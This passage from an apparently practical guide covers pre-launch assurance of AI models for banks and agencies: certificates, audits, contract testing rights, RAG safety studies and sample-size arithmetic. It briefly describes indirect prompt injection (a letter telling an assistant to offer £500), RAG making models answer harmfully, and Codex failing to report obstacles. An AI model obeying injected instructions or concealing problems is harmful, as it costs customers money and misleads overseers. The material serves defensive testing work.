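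The White House finished the framework in early August but did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the programme without naming the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

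Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September for records about the Trump administration's rules for releasing AI models (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus judged that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). By early November the White House had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

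Some of this secrecy has a purpose. Published test questions would help developers train their models to pass, and a detailed list of what a model can attack would help criminals. Neither reason applies to the general method, the threshold, the names of the companies or whether a model has completed testing. Officials could release all of those and keep the questions classified.

An ordinary bank can currently learn almost nothing from the programme. It doesn't know whether the government tested a model that is on sale, and there is no public standard for the model to pass. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention customers. It also calls on officials to make it easier for government agencies and community banks to use covered models for cyber defence, so a small bank might receive the model without the assessment. Because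 the tests concern hacking ability, a bank that knew its supplier's model was covered would have a reason to restrict what the model can reach on its network, but would know no more about the model's answers to mortgage questions.

By June 2026, Anthropic had given early access to Mythos to a small group of trusted partners that included banks, and was adding 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Those banks could run their own tests of the model on their own systems before most customers had access to it, so what they learned did not depend on the government disclosing anything.

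### Reviewing a developer's risk report

In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers a model poses and explains why it considers them acceptable. An independent reviewer can check the report without repeating every test. The reviewer lists the report's claims, traces each to its evidence, asks for evidence the developer left out, and judges whether the conclusion follows.

The government pilot that used GPT-4o to score suppliers' bids would make a good exercise for reviewers. They might accept the measurements and still ask how closely the synthetic tenders resembled real ones, who chose the 5% tolerance, and whether that person had seen the results before choosing it.

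The reviewer needs the developer's unredacted evidence, which other outsiders will not see. The published review should therefore state whether the removed material supports the report's conclusion and whether the developer also withheld anything from the reviewer. The review can influence the release only if the person deciding on it receives the review beforehand. A review published two months after launch can correct the record and improve the next report, but customers will already be using the model.

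The review is useful to a bank mainly as a list of weak points. For example, if the reviewer thinks the developer relied too heavily on customers to monitor misuse, the bank knows to test its own misuse monitoring hardest.

### The promise to hire auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September agreed dates for carrying it out. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

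| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls and, if possible, have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping to the accord |

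The companies can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. An auditor who starts in December may also have little to audit against, because the minimum standards are not due until a month later. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, which is too early to have much evidence of how the controls work over time.

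The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The access controls matter much more for a bank that plans to let an agent into its internal systems than for one that plans to use an assistant only to answer questions from a fixed set of documents.

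The agreement does bring directors and outsiders into companies that, as Stelling and colleagues found, mostly had no commitment to internal audit. It also lets a customer of one of the six ask in January who the auditor is, what the contract covers, which standard the auditor will apply, when the first report is expected, and whether customers may read it. If the developer can't answer, the bank should give the audit no weight in its launch decision. Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, so a bank that buys from them can't rely on this agreement for an audit of the seller.

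### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

If auditors are to start soon, they need a method. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a prototype, which they first released in January. The Carnegie Mellon team thinks that audits too often examine a system's results after launch and neglect the decisions that produced them. Its method covers both, from the first argument for building a system to monitoring in use, and has four parts:

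- A **responsibility matrix** sets out how far each group is involved at each stage. The groups include leaders, designers, developers, the people who deploy and use the system, and the communities it affects.
- An **interview protocol** gives the assessor questions for each group, to find out whether its members did what the matrix expects of them.
- A **maturity matrix** describes good practice at every stage, so that the assessor can grade both the process and its results.
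- A **report template**, modelled on business accounting, includes recommendations for improvement.

For the mortgage assistant, the first matrix might make the lending department responsible for keeping the rule documents current. The assessor would ask the department how it does this and ask call-centre workers whether they ever receive outdated answers. If the accounts differed, the assessor would check the documents and a sample of answers, then grade the practice and recommend a fix. A test of the model alone could easily miss the problem, because the model might be accurately summarising an old rule.

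The researchers tried the method on two systems, one that a large private firm uses to tag business documents for later processing and one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, audit or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and able to reveal problems specific to each system.

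This evidence is encouraging but limited. The method's designers also ran both trials, so the results don't show how well an auditor new to the method would do with it. Six interviews can reveal objections but can't measure how often the method finds or misses a serious fault. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it needs larger and longer studies, and they do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. They also found that the timing of the review matters and that assessors need some flexibility in applying the method.

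Both systems were applications with a defined job. At the developer of a general-purpose model, an assessor could interview the engineers but not most of the people whom the model will affect, because who those people are depends on uses that the developer doesn't know about. The method therefore suits a bank or agency at least as well as it suits the seller. The researchers say that qualified people inside an organisation can use it too, and the materials are free online. An agency that can't afford an outside firm could therefore follow the same structured method, though its assessment wouldn't be independent.

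### Independence and what it would cost

Most outside checks leave the seller in control of something important, such as who does the testing, who pays for it, how many hours it takes or what customers read. Sullivan told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in what he called a "pay-for-play business", and Chowdhury said it is "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. Many evaluators have other commercial dealings with the companies they might assess. There is also no agreed standard, and Chowdhury says she works out with the client what "good" means in every engagement. This makes the test fit the product, but it also lets the client influence what counts as a pass.

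A developer can also buy a testing firm. The purchase does not invalidate the firm's earlier findings, but its staff now work for a company they may have assessed, and they may know about weaknesses in competitors' models. A customer relying on an old report should check who owns the tester now and who owned it when the report was written. Testing contracts can require the firm to disclose a sale and hand unfinished work to another tester.

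A paid test can still be useful. Banks' financial auditors are also paid by the banks they audit, but they work under licensing, detailed conflict-of-interest rules and public oversight. In the United States, these restraints took decades to build and still needed strengthening after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. AI testers have few such restraints, so customers must give more weight to the terms of each test and the reputation of the testers.

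Fathom proposes to build similar institutions for AI but does not estimate what they would cost. The people it interviewed would also gain from a bigger market for their services. The table lists their main proposals with some likely costs, along with two further remedies that address payment and secrecy.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against financial ties between tester and developer | Testers who hope for other work from the client | Fewer eligible testers in a field that is already short of them |
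| Accreditation of firms and individuals | Customers who can't tell which testers are competent | Fees and delay, which large firms can bear more easily than small ones |
| Shared minimum standards for a test | Narrow tests and results that no one can compare | Developers may prepare for the minimum and neglect the rest |
| Clear liability and specialist insurance | Testers who fear unlimited claims if a model later causes harm | Premiums that raise the price of every test |
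| A common fund, with an independent body assigning testers | Developers choosing and paying their own examiners | A levy or public money, and some poor matches between tester and model |
| A right to publish after a set period | Confidential or selectively released results | Developers may allow less access in return |

Brown would set up accreditation first, because clients can't easily tell which testers are competent. Accreditation would help a bank avoid an incompetent tester. It would help less if a competent tester had only 40 hours and no right to publish, so accreditors would have to check the terms of the work as well as the testers' qualifications.

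Developers have most reason to resist the last two remedies, which take the most control away from them. Large customers could get part of the benefit without waiting for new institutions. Several banks buying the same model could agree on one set of questions and make the full test report a condition of purchase. Each bank would spend some time negotiating and might pay a higher price, but a developer would find it harder to refuse ten banks than one. A bank that hires its own tester avoids relying on one paid by the developer, though the developer still controls how much of the model that tester can examine.

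## Reading the seller's certificates and documents

Before a bank pays for its own tests, it can ask the seller what others have already checked. The seller usually provides a SOC 2 report and sometimes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and sellers to US federal agencies add a FedRAMP authorisation. All three cover how the seller runs its business and protects its systems, but none requires the assessor to test the model's answers to questions.

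### What a SOC 2 auditor tests

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, meaning an auditor's formal opinion on whether an organisation's stated controls exist or work. It is not a certification, as a Journal of Accountancy podcast for auditors stresses. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' body, writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Only security is compulsory, so the buyer should check which others the seller chose. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

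The seller supplies the system description and list of controls, and the auditor supplies the tests, results and opinion. One control at Cohere, for example, is that staff lose access to systems when they leave. An auditor might pick 25 departures and check when each account was closed. If Cohere had failed to close the accounts of 5% of departing staff, a random sample of 25 would include none of those failures about 28% of the time. Still, each case has a clear right answer, whereas a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, says in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that traditional assurance suits products that give the same output every time.

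Cohere's *Trust Center*, the web page where the company offers its compliance papers, lists about 50 monitored controls. Their subjects include backups, passwords, staff conduct and encryption, but not a model's accuracy, bias or refusals. The closest control requires Cohere to test software changes before deploying them, and an auditor could confirm that a test took place without checking whether it was hard enough. Even an audit of "processing integrity", which sounds closer to the buyer's question, tests the seller's controls over processing and does not grade a sample of the model's answers.

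Two passages in a SOC 2 report deserve more attention than the auditor's opinion on the first page. The first lists the controls that the auditor assumes the customer has in place, such as closing the accounts of its own former staff. These are assumptions of use, and a bank that doesn't meet them can't rely on the opinion. The second names the suppliers whose controls the auditor left out. If the seller runs its service on a cloud company's computers, the auditor may have excluded the data centre, in which case the bank also needs the cloud company's report.

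A report may also be older than the model. In December 2026, a bank may be reading a report on calendar year 2025 while buying a model released in November 2026. The seller's password rules have probably changed little since the audit, but the audit can't have covered a model that didn't exist yet.

The AICPA has proposed adding AI to the criteria. According to Umesh, the draft adds points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data and the handling of training data. Comments close on 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors could adopt them earlier. The AICPA is also consulting on what a seller must include in its system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

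The change may be smaller than it looks. Points of focus are prompts for judgement, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every one. If that rule still applies in 2028, a seller could receive a clean opinion with no control against prompt manipulation, provided the auditor accepts that its other controls meet the criterion. Even a seller with such a control would have shown only that it addresses the problem, not how often manipulation still succeeds.

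### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the assessor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, tests its systems and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year in between. It applies to the activities named in its scope, which may cover the whole company or one product team.

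The standard expects an organisation to test its AI systems, but the assessor checks that a process exists and that people follow it. A developer with a release rule as loose as Cohere's could satisfy that check by following the rule. The statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the standard's controls and explains which it has left out, is more useful to a buyer than the certificate. It shows, for example, whether the seller excluded the controls on information for customers.

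Few assessors have long experience of this work. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that was itself accredited in May 2025. A bank should therefore look up the certifier's accreditation as well as the certificate.

### FedRAMP and inherited controls

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. An assessor tests a service against a catalogue of NIST controls, such as those for access, logging, encryption and the response to break-ins. The High level applies to unclassified data whose loss could have severe or catastrophic effects. Afterwards, the seller must keep scanning for flaws and reporting them, and assessors return each year. The assessment and monitoring cover only what is inside a defined boundary, and the agency is responsible for anything it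 connects from outside.

Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation in May 2026 without building its own compliant environment. Second Front (2026) announced that Cohere had inherited the existing authorisation of Game Warden, Second Front's platform for hosting other firms' software for government. Cohere needed no government sponsor and appeared on the official list in under 90 days, while the traditional route can take years.

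Inheritance is sensible because ten companies running software in the same guarded building don't each need to inspect the fence. However, a hole in the fence would expose all ten companies.

The announcement does not list the controls that Cohere inherited. On a platform of this kind, the host usually handles the data centre, the network boundary, central logging and container scanning. The seller remains responsible for flaws in its software, the safety of its updates and its engineers' access. The agency decides who may use the service, which records the model can reach and who reads the logs. An agency needs the actual division in writing, in the table that FedRAMP calls a customer responsibility matrix, because each party can easily assume that another is handling a control.

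The announcement also shows why buyers need to check which products an authorisation covers. In May, Cohere's generative and search models were available on Game Warden, but its agent platform, North, was only "coming soon". An agency that wanted to use agents could not assume that the authorisation covered them. Authorisation also does not make a model more likely to apply a benefits rule correctly.

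### A certificate that does involve testing answers

Some newer certificates cover more of what the buyer wants to know. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests of the agent's behaviour at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). In October, Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported that the AICPA had since joined AIUC in offering a certification that the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems.

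KPMG, the accounting firm, put its aIQ Capture agent through more than 900 tests for AIUC-1. The tests covered invented facts, unsafe content and instructions hidden in documents, among other problems, and found no critical or major vulnerability, CFO Dive reported. This is much better evidence of the agent's behaviour than a SOC 2 report. But there may have been few tests for each kind of failure. If 100 of them asked for facts and the agent invented none, it could still invent facts on about 3% of such questions. The agent may also have failed some tests in ways that the testers graded as minor.

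Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The seller also picks the auditor. AIUC runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors itself, whereas accredited outside bodies certify against ISO 42001. Buyers can at least look up who holds a certificate in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security body, which added AIUC-1 in June.

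For a bank that builds its own mortgage assistant, the certificate has a simpler limit, which is that the tested agent is someone else's. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, complained to Fathom that sellers of AI products rely on the credibility of the underlying model, which is like calling a car safe because it has a reliable engine. A bank can make the same mistake if it cites the certificate in its sign-off file as evidence about its own assistant.

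### When the attestation itself is in doubt

The best-documented recent case involves disputed allegations against Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In late December 2025, an email told hundreds of its clients that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible. It also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, had written the reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but described the files as drafts and denied the other allegations.

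An employee of one client then compared the files with people at other clients and published the results under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, found the same sentence about security software on staff computers in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports had identical test results. One control was that the company held cyber insurance, and every report stated that the auditor could not test it because no cyber incidents had occurred. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had described its own system.

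Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign that relied on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

Templates could well explain why many small companies describe their controls in the same words. They are a poor explanation for identical results, and an even poorer one for a result unrelated to its control. But the files were drafts, and an auditor could have corrected them before signing.

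The suspicion about Delve, whether or not it is justified, arose from a leak and from clients who compared notes, not from the profession's own checks. Audit firms undergo peer review once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that when a firm shows signs of risk, the reviewer should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. Starting in June, AICPA staff were to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process.

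A buyer with one report can't detect duplication, but a large bank holds reports on hundreds of suppliers and can run the same comparison in an afternoon, looking for shared passages in the test results. It can also confirm the auditor's licence, ask for the firm's latest peer review and check a few results against their controls. That last check would have exposed the insurance entry at once. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, likewise treats the affair as a lesson for companies that rely on SOC 2 when they vet suppliers, whatever its outcome. Cohere also collects SOC 2 reports from its own suppliers each year, so one careless auditor can weaken assurance at several points in a supply chain.

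### The rest of the seller's file

Certificates cover little of what a bank needs to know about the model, so the bank also needs the seller's technical papers. A model card describes a model's purpose, tests and known weaknesses, and a system card covers the model together with its safeguards. The bank should ask for the test results behind the card, including the exact model version, the number of prompts, which filters were active, how the developer graded the answers and the number of failures.

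A developer that follows good practice should have these records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises developers to keep model documentation, output tests and security settings in a form that links each model version to its training data and the systems that run it. It also recommends an independent assessment every year and after significant changes, and keeping results from before and after each repair. The guidelines list senior management and compliance teams as readers of the findings, so a customer will usually have to ask for them.

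Known limits are worth asking the seller about separately. OpenAI's disclosure about models that fail to mention a missing file is specific enough for a lending department to turn into a test case the same day, whereas a general warning that models make mistakes is of no use to it.

A penetration test summary has to cover the form in which the buyer will receive the model. Cohere's Trust Center offers the latest reports on its API and web application. A bank that will run the model on its own machines needs the test of the container. Cohere's safety framework describes that test, but the Trust Center does not list it separately. Cohere also tracks critical and high-risk findings until staff resolve them, so the bank should ask what happened to medium-risk findings.

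The detailed terms can contradict the impression that a compliance badge gives. Cohere's page lists HIPAA, the US health privacy law, among its compliance items. Further down, Cohere says it signs the agreement HIPAA requires only when it develops a custom model for a customer, and that customers should not submit health information through its hosted services. A public hospital that read only the badge could break the law by submitting patients' health information to those services.

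Cohere names nine sub-suppliers on the page, all in the United States, including Google Cloud for hosting and others for email and error reports. Such a list shows a bank where its data may go. It usually omits the software components inside the service and the firms that supplied training data, though attackers can get in through either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, a training-data company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, suffered a major breach through an attack on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to models. The bank should also ask for a list of components.

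### What EU law entitles a builder to see

In the European Union, some customers have a legal right to documents. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare and keep up to date information for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must let those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act. It must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input and output formats, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may still protect trade secrets.

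The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. A bank can invoke the duty if it builds a mortgage assistant on the model for use in the EU, but generally not if it only uses a finished product. In that case it has to rely on what the product's maker passes on.

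The minimum list does not include test results. Developers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations, but that documentation is for regulators. So the law helps a bank learn which kind of model it is buying and how to connect it, but the bank has to negotiate for information about how well the model performs.

### Contract terms that make testing possible

A bank with the skill and budget to test a model may still lack permission to do so. When its red team sends a hosted model hundreds of requests that look like attacks, the developer may mistake them for abuse and close the account. Cohere publishes rules for security researchers who look for flaws, but a bank testing whether its assistant will mislead borrowers needs permission in its own contract.

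| Right | Why the customer needs it | Wording to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Realistic attacks can look like abuse | Permission that excludes attempts to get past safeguards, or that ends at launch |
| To audit | Summaries leave out the evidence | A clause that lets the seller offer its SOC 2 report instead, which contains no model tests |
| To share and publish | Internal auditors, outside testers and supervisors have to read the results, and an agency may owe the public an account | Confidentiality terms that cover the customer's own findings |
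| To hear of incidents | Another customer's failure may be about to happen here | A definition of "incident" limited to stolen data, which leaves out a new jailbreak |
| To hear of version changes | The customer needs time to repeat its tests | Notice when a model retires, but not when its filters change under the same name |

Confidentiality limits who can read even routine documents. Cohere releases its SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. This is reasonable because the report describes Cohere's defences, but the agreement must also allow the bank's outside tester and its supervisor to read the report.

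Private deployment can replace some of these rights with physical control. If the licence permits, a bank that holds the model on its own machines can test it at any time without triggering the developer's alerts. The version also stays the same until the bank installs another. The bank still depends on the seller to tell it about flaws found elsewhere.

Garland suggests testing the seller's confidence by asking whether it will underwrite the risk. A seller that describes its model as thoroughly validated but accepts no liability for wrong answers may just be legally cautious. The customer still bears the cost of those answers, however, and should set its testing budget accordingly.

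### From papers to a gap list

The review should end in a gap list, a table with three columns: the claims the customer needs to be true, the document that supports each one, and what the customer must test itself. The customer should list these claims before opening the seller's file. Otherwise staff tend to adopt the claims that the documents happen to support, and end up with strong evidence about matters such as password security but not about what the customer needs to know.

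For a bank that plans to install Cohere's model privately for its mortgage assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Claim the bank needs | Paper that supports it | What the bank must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| The seller manages AI risk in an orderly way | ISO 42001 certificate and statement of applicability | Check the scope, and ask for the release record of this version |
| The container has no known serious flaw | Penetration test summary for the container and version | Scan the container on arrival and test it inside the bank's network |
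| Customer data stays inside the bank | Deployment design and contract; the SOC 2 report is of little help, because it concerns the seller's systems | Watch for outgoing connections during a trial |
| The model keeps to the chosen guardrails | Developer's test results, if they cover the same version and safety mode | Repeat a sample in the bank's own languages and subjects |
| The assistant quotes lending rules correctly | None | Test it on the bank's documents and real types of question |
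| Call-centre staff notice wrong answers | None; the developer assumes it | Plant errors in a trial and count how many staff catch |
| The bank will know when the model changes | Contract clause on notice | Record the installed version and keep a fixed set of questions to rerun |

A document fully supports a claim only if it covers the right version, form of delivery and period, and if somebody other than the seller's sales team produced it. If it fails one of these conditions, the bank may still be able to record it as partial support and test a smaller sample than it would with no document.

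The bank should put more effort into gaps where a mistake could do serious harm. Nadkarni told Fathom that bringing in outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. A wrong interest rate can lead a borrower to lose a house, so the bank should check the rates the assistant quotes far more thoroughly than its tone. If the bank can neither find a document supporting an important claim nor test the claim itself, it has to obtain a new contract term, narrow the use so that it no longer depends on the claim, or decline to launch.

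No document supports the two claims in this list that most directly concern the borrower, and only the bank can test them.

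## Designing and running the customer's pre-launch test

The developer tests the model on its own, or inside an application the developer built. The bank then adds its own documents and instructions, and perhaps tools or further training. Any of these can change how the model behaves, so good results from the developer may shorten the gap list but can't replace a test of the finished application.

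### How documents change a model's answers

Many business assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. This helps the model answer from current material instead of its training data, but combining a safe model with safe documents does not guarantee a safe assistant.

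*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested that assumption. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly for the worse. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Its unsafe answers covered seven of the 16 categories of harm without documents and all 16 with them.

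Dangerous paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase. Two automated judges found a harmful answer in 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. With the other sets, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. In one example, a model was given a passage about police using GPS to track vehicles and turned it into advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful details from its training that it had left out when it had no documents. The researchers suspect that models learn to refuse harmful questions mainly in plain conversation, and that a request to summarise documents is too different for the training to carry over.

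The effect varied a lot between models. With harmless paragraphs, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemma-7B looked safe with documents largely because it was bad at using them. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs contained the answers.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes more cleanly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models were most harmful when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer clearly increased harm in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, while unrelated documents made all five safer.

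The Bloomberg result therefore holds for some models but not others, and a bank can't tell which kind it has by testing the model without documents. Of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe with relevant ones. A bank's fraud files also resemble the most harmful condition, because they explain how frauds work. Both studies used older or smaller models than a bank would probably buy today, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their test questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service, which is another reason for a bank to negotiate the right to test.

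### Instructions, tools and fine-tuning

Models can ignore instructions without anyone noticing. An and colleagues told models to use only the supplied documents in one version of their test, and to use their own knowledge as well in another. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both. The researchers also asked harmless questions with five irrelevant paragraphs attached. A model that used only those paragraphs would have answered none correctly, but Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium answered 29% correctly from memory, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2% correctly.

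Even a harmless answer is a problem for a bank if it comes from the model's training data, because the model may give another bank's refund rule as this bank's policy. Instructions can also improve behaviour. OpenAI, for example, used them to reduce how often Codex failed to report obstacles. Either way, the bank needs to test the instructions it has written.

Tools bring further risks. According to Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Yu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that agents with search tools become less safe largely regardless of what the search returns. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's own tests, by contrast, the content of the documents made most of the difference, but they gave the models the documents directly and did not test agents. Whichever explanation is right, access to tools also makes errors more harmful. For example, an assistant that can issue refunds may pay out money before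 anyone reads its letter.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples, such as a bank's past letters. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards. It gives no estimate of how much, so a bank that fine-tunes a model should run the same test cases before and after fine-tuning. The bank can also follow IMDA's advice to disable one component at a time to help find whether a fault comes from the instructions, the documents or a filter.

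### Deciding what counts as a bad reply

For example, a bank that answers 200,000 complaints a year might build an assistant that reads each complaint, looks up the bank's policy and drafts a reply. The figures below are illustrative and assume that staff send the drafts unchanged. If staff catch half of the bad drafts, half as many reach customers.

The bank should carefully define a bad reply before it sees any drafts. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, notes that "faithfulness" to a document can mean that the document supports the answer or only that it doesn't contradict it. If a draft promises a refund within five days and the policy gives no time limit, the draft is faithful only in the second sense. Average quality scores can also hide a decisive error, since a letter that gets the refund wrong is a bad reply even if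 it is polite and complete.

Complaints specialists could sort the failures by severity and give each class its own pass mark:

| Severity | Example | Pass mark | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Another customer's account number, or the wrong deadline for going to an ombudsman | No failures in 30,000 drafts that software checks against the bank's records | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts fail |
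| Serious | The wrong refund, or no answer to part of the complaint | No failures in 300 drafts that specialists read | Fewer than about 1% fail |
| Minor | Stilted or repetitive wording | No more than 8 failures in the same 300 drafts | Fewer than 5% fail |

The people who will approve the launch should agree to the pass thresholds before the test. Otherwise a team that finds two serious failures will be tempted to reclassify them as minor. IMDA says that no single threshold suits every application and leaves the choice to each organisation.

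The bank can choose a pass mark by measuring how well staff do the job now. It can mix staff-written letters with the assistant's drafts and have specialists grade them without knowing which is which. If 3% of the staff letters contain serious errors, an assistant that makes serious errors in 1% of its drafts would improve on that rate. The bank should also compare the kinds of error, because the assistant may make different ones, or repeat the same one in hundreds of letters before anyone notices.

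### Choosing the complaints

The main test set should be a random sample of recent complaints, with personal details removed. Project teams often write their own test cases instead, and these tend to be short, clear and about one problem. A real complaint may be four angry pages about three problems, with a photograph of a bank statement attached. A perfect score on the invented cases is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will handle real complaints well.

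Even a random sample will contain few rare cases. If bereaved relatives send 0.5% of complaints, or 1,000 a year, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The bank therefore needs extra test sets for groups where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as bereaved relatives and fraud victims. It should report the results for each set separately, because adding the extra cases to the random sample would distort the overall failure rate.

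Some test letters should also contain hidden instructions. Someone complaining to the bank could hide a sentence in their letter that tells the assistant to offer £500, and the model might treat it as an instruction from the bank. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the developer can't test for it fully without knowing how the bank's application handles incoming letters.

IMDA suggests using at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size are reasonable for finding common faults but too small to show that faults are rare. If all 50 bereavement letters pass, the failure rate in that group could still be almost 6%, or 58 bad letters a year.

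### How much a clean test proves

If the assistant makes no serious errors in the 300 representative complaints, the bank can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%, as with a red team's 300 failed attacks. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 good drafts in a row would be only about 5% (0.99^300). But 1% of 200,000 is 2,000, so even after a perfect test, the assistant could still produce up to 2,000 bad replies a year.

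A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide three by the number of clean cases.

| Clean cases in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad replies a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

If specialists took ten minutes to read each draft, 30,000 drafts would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The bank therefore uses software to test drafts against the strictest pass mark. The software can compare an account number or a deadline with the bank's records in a fraction of a second, but it can't judge whether a letter has answered the complaint.

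A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of seeing at least one failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses. Published guidance sometimes gets this arithmetic wrong. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says in AI Verify Foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts are enough, and IMDA repeats the figure in its guidance. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

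A small test can also fail a good assistant. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the assistant still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 drafts. The bank could instead test 473 drafts and allow one error, which gives the same assurance that the rate is below 1% and reduces the chance of failing this assistant to 8%. It has to choose between the two rules before testing, because extending a 300-draft test after finding an error would give a bad assistant a second chance to pass.

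### Repeated runs and imperfect graders

A language model can reply well to a complaint on one run and badly to the same complaint on the next. If a complaint produces a bad reply one time in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time and five runs will miss it 33% of the time. Repeated runs help find unstable replies, but they are no substitute for more complaints. Running 300 complaints ten times produces 3,000 drafts but still covers only 300 situations. The bank can count the first run towards the pass mark and use the others to look for faults that need repair.

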